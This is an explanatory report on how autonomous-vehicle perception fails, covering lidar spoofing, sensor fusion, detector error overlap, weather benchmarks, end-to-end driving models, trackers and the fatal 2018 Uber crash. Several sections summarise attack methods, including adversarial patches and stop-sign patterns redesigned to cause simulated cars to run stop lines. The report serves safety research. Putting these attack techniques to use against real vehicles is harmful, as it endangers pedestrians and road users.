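The researchers then simulated a vehicle controlled by Apollo, a publicly available driving system, driving towards a stationary car at 40 km/h. When the interference began 20 metres from the car, the vehicle crashed in all ten runs with the VLP-16's measured weakness, and in all ten with that of the Robosense Helios, a 2021 model with randomised timing. It never crashed with the XT32's measured weakness.

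Fingerprinting soon proved to be an incomplete defence. In their 2025 conference paper, *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues removed at least 96% of the points within a limited angle on three commercial lidars, despite fingerprinting. This attack requires some knowledge of when the target lidar scans. They also interfered with the lidar of a real vehicle travelling at 60 km/h and, in a separate test, made a vehicle running public driving software crash into a mock car.

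More elaborate fingerprints would need more laser power, which could harm people's eyes. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) instead tries to recover the scene from the raw light signal, before the lidar reduces it to points.

So a result for one lidar doesn't reliably predict the result for another, and a defence that works one year may not work the next. The nine sensors in the first study came from suppliers such as Velodyne, Ouster and Hesai. Waymo designs its own lidars, so these figures don't apply directly to its robotaxis.

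### Does fusion remove single-sensor failures?

How the software combines sensor data partly determines whether lidar and radar make up for faults in camera software, as Waymo's reply on skin tone implied they do.

*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three fusion designs. Early fusion combines raw or lightly processed data. Mid-level fusion converts each sensor's data into features, the numerical patterns that a network computes on the way to a detection, and then merges the features. Late fusion processes each sensor's data separately until near the end and often combines finished detections. *Fusion is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) instead counts the merging of features as early fusion.

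Suppose a vehicle with late fusion approaches the man in the dark coat. The camera detector discards him because his score is too low, but the lidar detector reports a person. The software keeps him if it accepts a detection from either sensor, but discards him if it requires both to agree. The earlier example, in which a camera and a lidar that each miss 10% of adults together miss only 1%, used the first rule. Under the second, they would miss 19%. However, the first rule also accepts every false detection from either sensor.

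With mid-level fusion, there may be no separate lidar detection to fall back on. The network learns in training how to combine camera and lidar features, and bad camera features can spoil good lidar ones.

Cheng and colleagues showed this by disturbing only the camera images of six camera-lidar detectors and one camera-only detector. Printed patterns on the target object cut its average detection score from 0.728 to 0.156. On two of the camera-lidar detectors, a pattern placed in the background cut the mean average precision for nearby objects from 0.824 to 0.353. Most of the tests were digital, but some used simulation or physical objects.

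Other researchers have tested detectors with one sensor removed completely. *SB-BEVFusion* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) compares BEVFusion, a widely used public detector, with UniBEV and with the researchers' own modified version of BEVFusion. *MambaFusion* (2026) reports a similar test of a fourth detector. The table shows how much of its normal mean average precision each detector kept on nuScenes.

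| Detector | Without cameras | Without lidar |
|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 84% | 2% |
| UniBEV | 91% | 55% |
| SB-BEVFusion | 96% | 30% |
| MambaFusion | 85% | 67% |

Without lidar, BEVFusion detected almost nothing, although its cameras were working. UniBEV did far better with the same images, so the images can't have been the main problem. Training appears to matter a great deal. Essl and colleagues trained their version on a mix of examples from both sensors, from lidar alone and from cameras alone, while MambaFusion's developers randomly switched off sensors during training. A carmaker could do the same without outsiders knowing.

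The detectors in the table depend mostly on lidar. Zhou and colleagues tested five public camera-radar models, two for detecting objects and three for estimating distances, and found that they depend more on the camera than on radar. They blurred or distorted the camera images in eight ways and corrupted the radar data in three, one sensor at a time. Moderate camera disturbances severely degraded the results, while radar disturbances had smaller effects, especially on object detection.

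Zhou and colleagues attribute this resistance to bad radar data partly to the models' strong dependence on detailed camera features. A network that makes little use of radar will lose little when the radar fails, but the radar will also give it little help when the camera fails.

### What happens when sensors disagree?

Two working sensors can also contradict each other. Essl and colleagues used recordings from *MultiCorrupt* (2024), a benchmark that adds ten kinds of fault to nuScenes data, including misalignment between the camera and lidar. On a real car, a knock to a sensor mount could cause the same misalignment.

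BEVFusion's overall nuScenes score, which also takes into account the accuracy of positions and sizes, fell from 0.70 with well-aligned sensors to 0.42 with severely misaligned ones. With lidar alone it was 0.54, so the detector did better without cameras than with severely misaligned ones. The same was true of the version that Essl and colleagues trained to cope with missing sensors, which scored 0.70 with lidar alone and 0.44 with severe misalignment.

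A detector therefore also needs to recognise when a sensor has become unreliable. *SARFusion* (2026) proposes a network that chooses camera data, lidar data or both for each object, because fog may affect a whole scene while distance or a local fault affects only part of it. Zhou and colleagues recommend checking whether the sensors agree and giving less weight to a doubtful one.

These experiments show that fusion doesn't always remove single-sensor failures, but they don't show how often such failures remain in production vehicles. Zhou et al., Essl et al. and Cheng et al. all used public models and nuScenes recordings, and mostly measured detections frame by frame. Zhou et al. also disturbed only one sensor at a time, which may make fusion look better than it would in heavy fog, which degrades both camera and lidar.

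### Cameras alone or several sensors?

Musk called lidar "a fool's errand" in 2019, and Tesla removed radar from its cars in 2021. Cost is one reason to use only cameras. *L'approche hétérodoxe d'Elon Musk en matière de robotaxis mise à l'épreuve*, a French report on Tesla's Cybercab, notes that the company promotes the robotaxi's low production cost.

Cheaper hardware also makes it easier to build a large fleet. Eastland describes Tesla's strategy as starting with minimal hardware and improving the software with data from millions of customers' cars. Such a fleet will record many more children and people in dark coats than any research dataset contains, so a failure caused by gaps in public training data may well not recur. But more data can't help the software detect a person the camera failed to record.

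Another argument against extra sensors is that their data can conflict, and the software may rely on the wrong sensor. The misalignment results partly support this. But a conflict can also serve as a warning. If the lidar reports an obstacle that is missing from the camera image, the car can slow down until it gets a clearer view. A camera-only car gets no such warning, but it also doesn't slow down for lidar false alarms.

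Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, considers cameras a reasonable choice for a system that assists a driver or roughly matches human performance, since people drive with their eyes. But he argues that weak sensors make safety level off too early for a driverless vehicle, which has to be much safer than people. Carscoops' *Musk Called Lidar A Fool's Errand* (2026), which covers his talk, reports that Waymo processes each sensor's data separately before fusing them. In one of Dolgov's examples, from a dust storm in Phoenix, the lidar could pick out a pedestrian while the cameras recorded almost nothing. The example shows that lidar can work when cameras fail, but because Waymo chose it, it doesn't show how often that happens.

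Driving records don't settle the argument either. By August 2026, Waymo had driven 220 million miles with no one but passengers on board, while Tesla reported 380,000 driverless miles, according to Carscoops. Eastland blames Tesla's slow progress on its lack of sensors other than cameras, but the companies also differ in other ways, such as Waymo's reliance on detailed maps. NHTSA's investigation of Teslas in poor visibility is more directly relevant.

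Lidar, which Lambert argues would solve Musk's problem with grey kittens, would solve the part that comes from darkness and colour, but it could still miss a kitten because kittens are small. At 24 metres, the scan lines of a lidar like the XT32 are 42 centimetres apart, and an animal 15 centimetres tall could fit between them. With 128 evenly spaced lines over 40 degrees, the gap would be 13 centimetres, so at least one line would hit the kitten. The detector would then have to tell a kitten from a paper bag using as little as one row of points.

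## How much does a failure depend on the particular detector?

Two cars with identical cameras may record the same murky image of a man in a dark coat, yet only one may brake for him because their software differs. A failure that many public detectors share is more likely to recur in a carmaker's proprietary detector than a failure that affects only one of them.

### What differs between detectors

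A two-stage detector, such as Faster R-CNN, first picks out image regions that may contain an object and then classifies each one. A one-stage detector, such as those in the YOLO family, predicts all the boxes and labels in a single pass, which is usually faster. Both kinds start with a backbone, a network that turns pixels into features. Developers often use backbones already trained on the same few public photo collections, so detectors with different names can have a lot in common.

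Many newer driving networks combine the images from all the cameras into one top-down map, called a bird's-eye view, and locate objects there instead of drawing boxes in the image. Some estimate the depth of each pixel to decide where it belongs on the map. If darkness makes that estimate wrong, the network may place the man in the dark coat ten metres from his true position.

Carmakers choose their own training images and confidence thresholds, and they often compress the network to run fast enough on a chip in the car. A common method is to store the network's numbers with 8 bits instead of 32. Karimov, Imani and Kazakov (2025), in *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection*, did this to five sizes of the YOLO12 detector. On clean photographs, average precision fell by about 3 to 7 points.

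Compression had little effect on most of the models' robustness to blur, but it made them more sensitive to noise, the grain that appears in dim light. Under medium noise, the largest model lost 27% of its score before compression and 35% after. The smallest lost about 60% either way, so size mattered more than compression. A carmaker that picks a small network to save computing power may introduce a weakness that a larger research model doesn't have.

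Some errors, such as missing a man the camera hasn't recorded, don't depend on the detector. Many detectors can also share errors because their training images lack the same kinds of people. But each network also makes errors of its own, which depend on its layout, its training and even the random numbers it started from.

### How often do detectors make the same mistake?

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran seven public detectors on 2,000 images from a driving simulator and measured how often their misses, false detections and wrong labels coincided. YOLOv8n, a small YOLO model, got 19% of objects wrong. Their figures imply that the other detectors also made roughly the following shares of YOLOv8n's errors.

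| Detector | Share of YOLOv8n's errors it also made |
|---|---|
| YOLOv5n | 80% |
| SSD | 79% |
| YOLOv11n | 75% |
| RetinaNet | 52% |
| RT-DETR | 49% |
| FCOS | 40% |

If the errors were unrelated, these shares would be only about 15% to 23%. An error in one public detector is therefore a good reason to expect the same error in another, though it is far from certain.

Nagao and Machida conclude that detectors with similar architectures tend to make the same errors, but architecture can't fully explain the overlap. SSD is not a YOLO model, yet it made almost as many of YOLOv8n's errors as YOLOv5n did. SSD and YOLOv8n were the least accurate of the five detectors with published individual scores, so they may fail on the same difficult objects. The number of stages doesn't explain the differences in shared errors either, since SSD and FCOS are both one-stage detectors.

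Five detectors of different designs were all wrong about the same 4% of objects. If their errors were unrelated, all five would be wrong about only roughly 0.02%. A production detector is most likely to get these same objects wrong too, at least if its camera produces a similar image. But the scenes were all simulated in one virtual town, and the detectors may have been trained on some of the same photographs.

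### Do attacks work on other detectors?

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that an attacker computes to make a detector miss or misidentify an object. If the target's software is closed, the attacker computes the pattern using a public model instead, called a surrogate, and hopes it also works on the target.

An attack's success rate depends heavily on how closely the target model is related to the model used to compute the attack. In *SwitchPatch* (2025), patterns computed on one YOLO version fooled a different YOLO version 47% to 50% of the time in the main comparison, and fooled EfficientDet, a detector from a different family, 26% to 31% of the time. In the least successful scenario, the rates were about 20% and 10%. An average over all these pairs would be of little use for predicting the rate against a carmaker's detector, because the attacker doesn't know which public model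 that detector most resembles.

Other researchers report better results across detector families. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) describes patches that transferred well between YOLO models and Faster R-CNN in both directions. Low success in one study may therefore reflect a weak attack rather than a robust detector. *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) also reports high success across several architectures, but its attack changes pixels throughout the image, which a sticker on a sign can't do.

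Attackers tune a patch to one network, which is one reason to expect attacks to recur less widely than natural failures, such as missing a small child or a person in a dark coat. For example, all eight detectors that Li and colleagues compared missed children more often than adults. Researchers have also tried attacks on four commercial cars, which tests whether failures recur in production vehicles more directly than any comparison of public models.

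### Which detectors cope with fog, snow and darkness?

Researchers often test detectors by adding artificial fog, blur or darkness to clean recordings. Xie, Kong and colleagues did this to nuScenes images at three levels of severity in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024). The table covers 22 camera-only detectors, several of them variants of the same design, and shows how much of their normal score they kept, averaged over the three levels.

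| Condition | Worst detector | Average | Best detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 55% | 77% | 93% |
| Motion blur | 46% | 59% | 71% |
| Darkness | 12% | 45% | 66% |
| Snow | 14% | 35% | 59% |

All the detectors got worse in all four conditions, so it is safe to predict that another camera-only detector would too, but not by how much. In darkness, the best detector kept more than five times as much of its score as the worst.

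In snow, the ten detectors that estimate depth kept 14% to 31% of their score, while the twelve that don't kept 36% to 59%. Xie and colleagues attribute the gap to bad depth estimates. However, most of the depth-estimating detectors also used much smaller images, 704 by 256 pixels instead of up to 1,600 by 900, which could explain part of the gap.

Lidar made a much larger difference in the dark. A camera-only version of BEVFusion fell from 0.41 to 0.11 on the nuScenes score, while the camera-lidar version fell only from 0.71 to 0.68. The lidar-only version scored 0.69, so adding the dark camera images lowered the score slightly.

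Snow affects lidar as well. *MambaFusion* reports a comparison in artificial snow, where camera-only detectors had a mean average precision of about 5%, two lidar-only detectors had 28% and 56%, and fused detectors had 53% to 67%. These scores partly reflect each detector's accuracy in clear weather. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) found that fused detectors lost more accuracy when the lidar data were corrupted than when the camera images were, which fits their heavy reliance on lidar.

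*MSC-Bench* (2025) tested six camera-lidar detectors with faults in one or both sensors. A camera failure or incomplete lidar echoes had little effect alone, but together they seriously degraded detection. Fog had little effect at the two milder levels but caused a sharp drop in performance at the third. A carmaker that tested only in moderate fog could miss such a drop.

### Do rankings hold in bad weather?

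Xie and colleagues found that detectors that score well on clean images usually score well on altered ones too. But a detector with a high score in clear weather may still lose much of it in bad weather. IS-Fusion was the most accurate of the six detectors in *MSC-Bench*, yet CMT was the most robust.

A ranking of models under one condition may not hold under another. *CrowdCC* (2026) compared how models that count people in crowds ranked under 23 kinds of image damage. Only eight of the 253 pairs of rankings had a correlation of 0.8 or higher. Crowd counting is a different task from driving, but the result is a reason for caution about using one robustness score to choose a detector for all weather.

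### Does artificial weather match real weather?

Artificial fog usually follows a simple formula. *FogDrive* (2026) computes each pixel as

*I* = *J t* + *A*(1 − *t*), with *t* = e^(−*βd*),

where *J* is the pixel's clear-weather value, *A* the brightness of the fog, *d* the distance and *β* the density of the fog. Visibility is the distance at which contrast falls to 5% of normal. If that is 100 metres, the man in the dark coat keeps 30% of his contrast at 40 metres. If visibility is 50 metres, he keeps only 9%.

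The formula models the loss of contrast with distance, but real fog can also be patchy, scatter a car's own headlights back into the camera, and wet the lens. The *FogDrive* dataset includes artificial fog for cameras and lidar but not for radar, because its developers concluded that an artificial radar effect wouldn't reproduce a real failure.

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) compared segmentation models' scores on artificially altered images and on real photographs taken in bad conditions. These models label every pixel instead of drawing boxes. Averaged over 15 alterations, the correlation with real conditions was 0.76. It was 0.87 for snow but only 0.35 for fog.

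The correlation between artificial brightness changes and real night images was only 0.27, which is unsurprising because the standard brightness alteration makes images lighter. Artificial frost, which overlays pictures of ice crystals, predicted performance in real fog with a correlation of 0.68, better than artificial fog did. The average correlation can therefore be high even when some alterations predict real performance for the wrong reason or not at all.

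A high correlation also means only that models that do well on artificial snow tend to do well in real snow. Performance could still drop much more or much less in real snow than in artificial snow.

Xie and colleagues checked their alterations by training a detector on daytime recordings and testing it on real night recordings. Its score fell from 0.39 by day to 0.09 at night. Training with artificially altered images raised the night score to only 0.12, which suggests that the alterations partly resembled real darkness but were a poor substitute for night recordings.

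### What if there is no separate detector?

An end-to-end network may not have a detector whose miss rate researchers can measure. Many recent ones are vision-language-action models, which build on a model trained on images and text and produce a planned path for the car. Researchers score the path instead of detection boxes.

Such scores can make a model look robust when it is ignoring the images. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language models on questions about driving scenes with clean images, damaged images or no images. According to *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025), the models often gave plausible answers without seeing the scene. In one set of questions, "going straight" was the right answer about 79% of the time.

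Path planning has a similar problem, because a car's current speed and direction predict much of where it will go next. Some planners barely get worse when their camera images are blank, but others depend on the images. In *Bridging Past and Future* (2025), blank images increased one planner's average path error from 0.59 to 2.76 metres.

End-to-end models also differ widely in how much degraded images affect them. *GWMDriveVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared published models on recorded scenes, scoring each four-second path out of 100. Halving the brightness of the images lowered AutoVLA's score by 9.1 points and ReCogDrive-8B's by 0.5, although their normal scores were within 1.5 points of each other. Switching from clean images to artificial snow reversed the order of 17 out of 55 pairs of models. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End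 Driving* (2026), the average path error in artificial snow was 1.18 metres for the planner UniAD and 7.69 metres for the planner ST-P3, though part of that gap may exist in clear weather.

Training can remove much of the weakness. Fu and colleagues trained one planner on a mix of clean, blurred and darkened images. This cut its average drop in score under blur and darkness from 2.20 points to 0.38 without lowering its normal score. The training also helped with motion blur, but hardly with other kinds of image damage. A carmaker could train its own planner in the same way.

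The average loss of a few points may understate the danger, because many scenes contain nothing the car might hit. In *Hidden Hazards*, Guo and Song (2026) selected 691 nuScenes scenes with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist in the car's path. They added artificial glare or dirt either over that road user or at the same height on the far side of the image. Covering the road user changed the planned path, while the same glare or dirt on the far side made almost no difference.

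The three tested models reacted differently. AutoVLA and Impromptu-VLA kept their speed or sped up when the road user was hidden, and AutoVLA's planned paths led to more collisions. Qwen-Drive slowed down, but it planned more collisions in fog. Damage that appeared only in the latest frame had little effect on models that also received earlier, clean frames. Hiding the road user also increased planned collisions for both models tested on real night recordings.

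Findings on separate detectors therefore still apply in part to end-to-end networks. If an image doesn't show the man in the dark coat clearly, an end-to-end network may plan as if he weren't there, much as a planner does when its detector misses him. But a detector's 70% miss rate can't be used to predict precisely how often an end-to-end network will fail to slow down.

The effects of attacks are even harder to predict. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared YOLOv8, used to find stop signs, with the end-to-end network in openpilot, a commercial driver assistance system with publicly available software. Random noise changed openpilot's estimate of the distance to a nearby car by only 0.3 metres on average. Auto-PGD, an attack that repeatedly adjusts pixels to increase the network's error,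 changed it by 34 metres. Noise harmed YOLOv8 more than Auto-PGD did, with an average precision of 70% under noise and 95% under Auto-PGD. The two networks had different tasks, so architecture may not be the only reason for the difference.

In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) attacked only the camera images of two end-to-end driving models that also use lidar. One of their three attacks added ghost objects designed to overwhelm an object detector. The driving score, which combines route progress with penalties for collisions and traffic offences, fell by 99% in the worst case across all three attacks. They tested on a single simulated route of about 1.1 kilometres, so the result shows that such a drop is possible but not how common it is.

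### What have carmakers disclosed?

Carmakers have described their designs only in outline. Tesla said in 2021 that its network merged the images from its cameras into one top-down view. Its release notes for version 12 of Full Self-Driving described a single end-to-end network for driving on city streets. Waymo processes each sensor's data separately before combining the data, according to Dolgov.

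These descriptions help rule out some comparisons. For example, a result for a detector that handles one image at a time is weak evidence about a network that combines several cameras. But the descriptions don't include the training images, confidence thresholds, degree of compression or miss rates in the dark. The public results show that such details can change the outcome severalfold, and software updates can change these details after the vehicle is sold.

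Fu's team includes staff of Great Wall Motor, and Song works at a research institute of Geely; both companies are Chinese carmakers. Their studies show that engineers in the industry know about these weaknesses. But both studies tested published models, so they don't show whether the companies' own cars have the same weaknesses.

Openpilot is unusual because outsiders can run its network on any images they like. With most production cars, they can only put something in front of the car and watch how the car responds.

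## When does a missed detection change what the vehicle does?

Whether perception errors change what the vehicle does depends on when they occur and how the tracking, planning and braking software uses the remaining detections. A car can miss a pedestrian in many camera frames and still stop for him. It can also hit a pedestrian after detecting him for more than five seconds.

### How a tracker handles misses

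A typical tracker stores a position and speed for each object. When a new frame arrives, it calculates where the object should be, looks for a detection near that spot and corrects its estimate. If it finds none, it keeps using calculated positions for a while and then deletes the object.

The effect of a missed detection depends heavily on how many detections in a row the vehicle's software needs to start tracking an object, and how many misses in a row make it stop. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) lists both numbers for three trackers. Of the two from public driving systems, Apollo's needs four detections to start and six misses to stop, and Autoware.AI's needs three and five. The third, from a research paper, needs four and forty. At twenty frames a second, six misses last 0.3 seconds and forty last two seconds.

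Suppose a detector misses the man in the dark coat in 70% of frames, at random. With Apollo's settings, the software takes almost nine seconds on average to get the four detections in a row it needs to start tracking him, during which a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 120 metres. It then loses him again after 1.25 seconds on average. With the forty-miss setting it would almost never lose him, but it would take just as long to start tracking him. So tracking makes up for missed detections of someone the car is already tracking, but it delays the response to someone who has just appeared, such as a child running out from behind a van.

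A tracker that keeps real objects for longer also keeps false ones for longer. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a review of 121 papers, gives the example of an attacker who uses a laser to create a ghost car in lidar data. It is difficult to make a modern lidar report a ghost within 5 metres, which is close enough to trigger immediate hard braking. But a moving ghost at a safe distance can also cause hard braking. The tracker estimates the ghost's speed, the prediction software may extend its path in front of the real car, and the planner then brakes to avoid a collision.

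### Ten misses in a row

If a detector misses a pedestrian in 20% of frames, and the misses are independent, the probability that it misses him in every frame of a given ten-frame sequence is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million.

But misses in successive frames often share a cause, such as the man's dark coat or mud on the lens. If the cause lasts for all ten frames, the detector misses him in all of them or in none, and the probability of ten misses in a row approaches 20%.

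Many real cases probably lie in between. In a simple model, the detector misses a given frame with probability *p*, and each miss is followed by another with probability *q*. The probability of *n* misses in a row is then

*P* = *p q*ⁿ⁻¹.

The table shows the result for ten frames and an overall miss rate of 20%.

| Chance that another miss follows a miss | Chance of ten misses in a row |
|---|---|
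| 20% (independent) | 1 in 10 million |
| 50% | 1 in 2,560 |
| 90% | 1 in 13 |
| 100% | 1 in 5 |

A study that reported only the miss rate would give all four detectors the same score.

*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes a simulator experiment on missed detections, in which one car followed another. Raising the detection rate to about 75% prevented collisions, but raising it further made no difference. The length of the gaps between detections had a much greater effect on collisions.

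The number of misses it takes to cause a crash depends on the situation. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaches a stopped vehicle. The car's tracker loses the stopped vehicle after nine misses in a row, and five more lead to a crash. At a 20% miss rate, the probability of fourteen misses in a row is about one in six billion if misses are independent, but about one in twenty if 90% of misses are followed by another.

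Weather can change both how many errors occur and how they are grouped. Salay and colleagues therefore let the formula linking single-frame errors to dangerous sequences vary with driving conditions. In one of their examples, a detector repeatedly misplaces an oncoming car, so the tracker gets the car's speed wrong and the vehicle turns left in front of it.

### Stop signs that fooled detectors but not the car

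The effect of a missed detection also depends on distance. From 30 mph, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 15 metres to stop, so missing a stop sign at 40 metres does no harm if the car is tracking the sign well before the last 15 metres.

Wang and colleagues showed how much this matters for published attacks that use a pattern on a stop sign to make a detector miss it. They tested five combinations of three attacks and four detectors (YOLOv2, YOLOv3, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN). They placed printed signs by a real road and filmed them in sunshine with an iPhone, at distances from 45 metres down to 4 metres. They divided this range into nine bands and measured how often each detector found the sign in each band, using at least 400 frames per band.

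The rest of the experiment took place in a simulator. As the car approached a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph, the researchers randomly deleted detections at the rate they had measured for that distance. The remaining detections went to a tracker, then to Apollo's planner, then to software that controlled steering and speed. The researchers ran each combination ten times from different starting positions.

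The attacks made the detectors miss the sign in 5.2% to 71.2% of frames, averaged over the distance bands, but the simulated car did not cross the stop line in any run.

An attack called SIB made YOLOv3 miss the sign 53.1% of the time overall, but the detector still found it in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, near the braking distance. Those detections were enough for the car to be tracking the sign before it had to brake from 30 mph.

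The highest miss rate, 71.2%, came from an attack called RP2 on YOLOv2, but this figure greatly overstates the attack's effect. It is an unweighted average over nine distance bands, and in the five farthest, all beyond 20 metres, YOLOv2 never detected the unaltered sign either. The miss rate for the unaltered sign, calculated the same way, is 66.4%, so the attack added less than five percentage points. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLOv2 detected the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

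### Better-aimed attacks

Driving software may still be vulnerable to such attacks despite the lack of violations. After Wang and colleagues redesigned two of the three attacks to work at the distances that matter, the simulated car drove past many of the signs.

Attackers usually optimise a pattern on images of the sign at many sizes. Earlier researchers gave every size in a range equal weight, but a camera in an approaching car records more frames at small sizes than at large ones. The sign's size in pixels, *s*, is inversely proportional to its distance, so at a constant speed the number of frames at each size is proportional to 1/*s*². For example, the camera records about four times as many frames while the sign grows from 50 to 51 pixels tall as it does while the sign grows from 100 to 101.

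Wang and colleagues weighted the sizes accordingly. They also included only the sizes seen between the point where the detector begins to find an unaltered sign and the last point where the car can still stop. The table shows how often YOLOv5 missed the sign under an attack called FTE, before and after both changes.

| Distance | Original pattern | Redesigned pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 10–15 m | 0% | 4.3% |
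| 15–20 m | 0.3% | 47.2% |
| 20–25 m | 11.8% | 93.4% |
| 25–30 m | 51.6% | 99.7% |
| 30–35 m | 96.1% | 100% |

From 35 mph, the car needed about 20 metres to stop. It stopped every time with the original pattern, but crossed the line in all ten runs with the redesigned one. At 25 mph, it could start braking as late as about 10 metres from the line, where the detector still found the sign. Even a version of the pattern modified to work better at close range caused a violation in only one of ten runs at that speed.

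The researchers tested the redesign with RP2 on YOLOv2 and with FTE on YOLOv3 and YOLOv5. Overall, it raised the average violation rate from zero to around 70%, counting only the speeds at which the car reliably stopped for an unaltered sign.

The overall miss rate was almost useless for predicting these violations. When the researchers changed only the weighting of sizes in the RP2 attack, the overall miss rate rose from 71.2% to 74.2%, while violations at 25 mph rose from none to 90%. Within the distances that mattered, the miss rate rose from 33.1% to 54.7%.

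Whether the original FTE pattern caused violations depended on how hard the car braked. In a separate test at 35 mph with braking limited to 3.4 m/s², the pattern caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware.AI's. With braking at 6 m/s², it caused none with either. At the gentler rate, the car needs about 36 metres to stop, and at that distance YOLOv5 missed the sign in nearly every frame. A manufacturer that limits braking for comfort may therefore make its cars more vulnerable to misses at long range.

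An existing attack also succeeded without redesign when the target was a pedestrian. When the pedestrian wore a T-shirt with a published pattern on it, the simulated car hit them in 47% of runs, averaged over three detectors and three speeds. With YOLOv3 and YOLOv5, the car never hit the pedestrian at 25 mph, but at 35 mph it did in 80% and 60% of runs, respectively. Wang and colleagues give no collision rate for a pedestrian in an ordinary shirt, so some of these crashes may have been due more to the detectors' limited range than to the pattern.

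### How far can the simulation be trusted?

The researchers may have made the original attacks look weaker than they were by deleting each detection independently, which scattered the simulated misses even if the real ones in the video came in long runs. With the original RP2 pattern, YOLOv2 missed 23.8% of frames between 10 and 15 metres. At that rate, six independent misses in a row have a probability of about one in 5,500. If the misses came in long runs, the probability could be close to one in four, and a tracker with Apollo's settings would lose the sign.

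Ten runs are also too few to rule out occasional violations. If the car had a 25% chance of crossing the line in each run, it would still stop in all ten runs about 6% of the time.

Using a phone camera is another limitation, because a car camera has a different lens and processes images differently. With a car camera, the sign might be detectable from farther away, which would give the tracker more time, or only from closer. Simulators also have weaknesses, although Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which their simulator's results closely matched physical tests.

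Other features of the experiment favoured the attacker. Wang and colleagues had full knowledge of the detectors they attacked, which an attacker wouldn't have for a production car. A production car may also keep a sign in memory for longer than these trackers do, and it may use lidar to check for pedestrians that the camera misses. Wang and colleagues tested no commercial system, and they name Tesla's as an important one to test next.

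### How often do researchers test the whole system?

In 2022, Shen and colleagues surveyed attacks and defences and found that only 16 of 63 entries (25.4%) included a system-level test. There are more entries than papers because some papers covered more than one component. For camera object detection, the share was 7.4%, as mentioned earlier. By comparison, they cite earlier surveys in which all the attack papers on drones and 94% of those on speech and speaker recognition tested the whole system.

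According to one estimate, an attack on a camera detector could succeed in 98% of frames and still not affect tracking. This can happen when the tracker deletes an object only after forty misses in a row. If each frame independently has a 98% chance of a miss, the chance of missing the object in all of the next forty frames is about 45%.

Shen and colleagues simulated stop-sign attacks under 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting. The results for the perception component often contradicted those for the whole driving system.

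For *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2025) searched for papers published from January 2017 to January 2024, read 50 in full and kept 21 that reported a failure of the whole system, such as a collision. They had chosen the 50 for their apparent relevance to such failures, and some of the 21 were about drones, so 21 of 50 (42%) doesn't show that the share has risen since Shen and colleagues' survey. Searches found no newer count that used Shen and colleagues' method.

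### The Uber crash

Wang and colleagues' first experiment showed that a detector can miss a sign most of the time without changing what the car does. A car can also fail to brake for someone it has detected, as happened in a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona.

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had converted for testing struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car, which was not a production vehicle, had cameras, radar and lidar. It was running Uber's experimental automated driving system, with a human operator on board to supervise.

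The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents in the United States, used the car's data to reconstruct what the software did. Radar made the first detection, and the later classifications came from the lidar.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
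| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, and how it classified her affected the path it predicted for her. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would usually continue along that lane. It gave an unknown object no goal and treated it as stationary.

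The software could have corrected these assumptions by using her earlier positions, which showed her walking across the road. But every time it changed her classification, it stopped using those positions to predict her path. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the design did not account for jaywalkers. Even so, if the software had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, it might have predicted from her movement that she would cross.

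A test that only checked whether the system detected something where the woman was could have counted most of these moments as successes. A stricter test would have counted the wrong labels as errors, but would not have shown that changing the label erased the evidence of her movement.

The software's delay in recognising the emergency made the crash much harder to avoid. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 48 metres from the point of impact 2.5 seconds beforehand. With the 0.3-second delay used earlier, it would have had to brake at about 4.7 m/s² to stop in time. When the software recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres away and would have had to brake at about 11 m/s², more than the roughly 9 m/s² its brakes could manage on that road.

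Uber's software also limited automatic braking to 7 m/s². It could increase the braking by only 5 m/s² each second, so it would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach that limit, longer than the time left.

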